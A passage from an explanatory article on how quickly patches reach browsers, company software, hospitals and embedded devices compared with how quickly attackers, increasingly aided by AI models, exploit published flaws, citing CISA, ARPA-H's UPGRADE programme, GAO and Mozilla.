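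The US government has tried to speed up the installation of patches with deadlines. A 2026 CISA directive calls for patching the most dangerous flaws, such as those that attackers are already exploiting and can automate, within as little as three days. Three days is also the average time to attack that Rapid7 reported. CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies, and a deadline can't help if the manufacturer hasn't issued a patch or a hospital can't switch off the affected machine.

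ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme addresses those obstacles more directly. The plan ARPA-H announced in 2024 was to build detailed simulations of hospital equipment, search them for flaws, develop defences automatically and test each defence on the simulation before a hospital used it. If the programme works, a hospital could check that an infusion pump would still work after a patch, without taking a pump away from a patient.

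Few results are available beyond Trail of Bits' repairs to medical devices, and there seem to be no published figures for how long hospitals took to install them.

GAO's policy options include having a person approve consequential actions by AI security tools and checking the tools' output before and during use. Both seem sensible for a hospital, given how often automatic patches are wrong. They would also slow down patching, unless testing like UPGRADE's made approval quick.

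### Where defenders are ahead

In the data, defenders have the clearest advantage in browsers and other software whose makers can find flaws with the best models and ship repairs themselves. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in April, four months before the release of the downloadable model that later attacked Firefox in the test. Updated copies of Firefox are permanently protected against the flaws that Mozilla finds and ships repairs for in that time. Mozilla's advantage on the next set of flaws lasts only as long as it gets strong models earlier than attackers, a lead the UK institute currently estimates at four to seven months. The Firefox test shows that defenders can also lose the advantage for a week or two at a time, whenever a repair is public but not yet shipped.

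Cloud services should have a similar or larger advantage, though with less direct evidence.

For software that companies install themselves, a head start of four to seven months looks sufficient only if attackers can't learn about the flaw from the patch. If a vendor released a patch on the day it found such a flaw, half of the organisations would have installed it within about three months, leaving one to four months to spare. Once a patch reveals a serious flaw, however, the first attack comes in about three days, while installation takes 87, so attackers are ahead for most of that time. Companies have been spared the worst because attackers have exploited so few of the available flaws. The $1,000 attacks on Firefox suggest that attackers held back partly because of the cost, which is falling.

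Defenders of hospitals, factories and embedded devices have no measured advantage, and each newly published flaw may leave them worse off until someone can install the repair. If a device will never get a repair, its owner can only replace it or keep it away from attackers.
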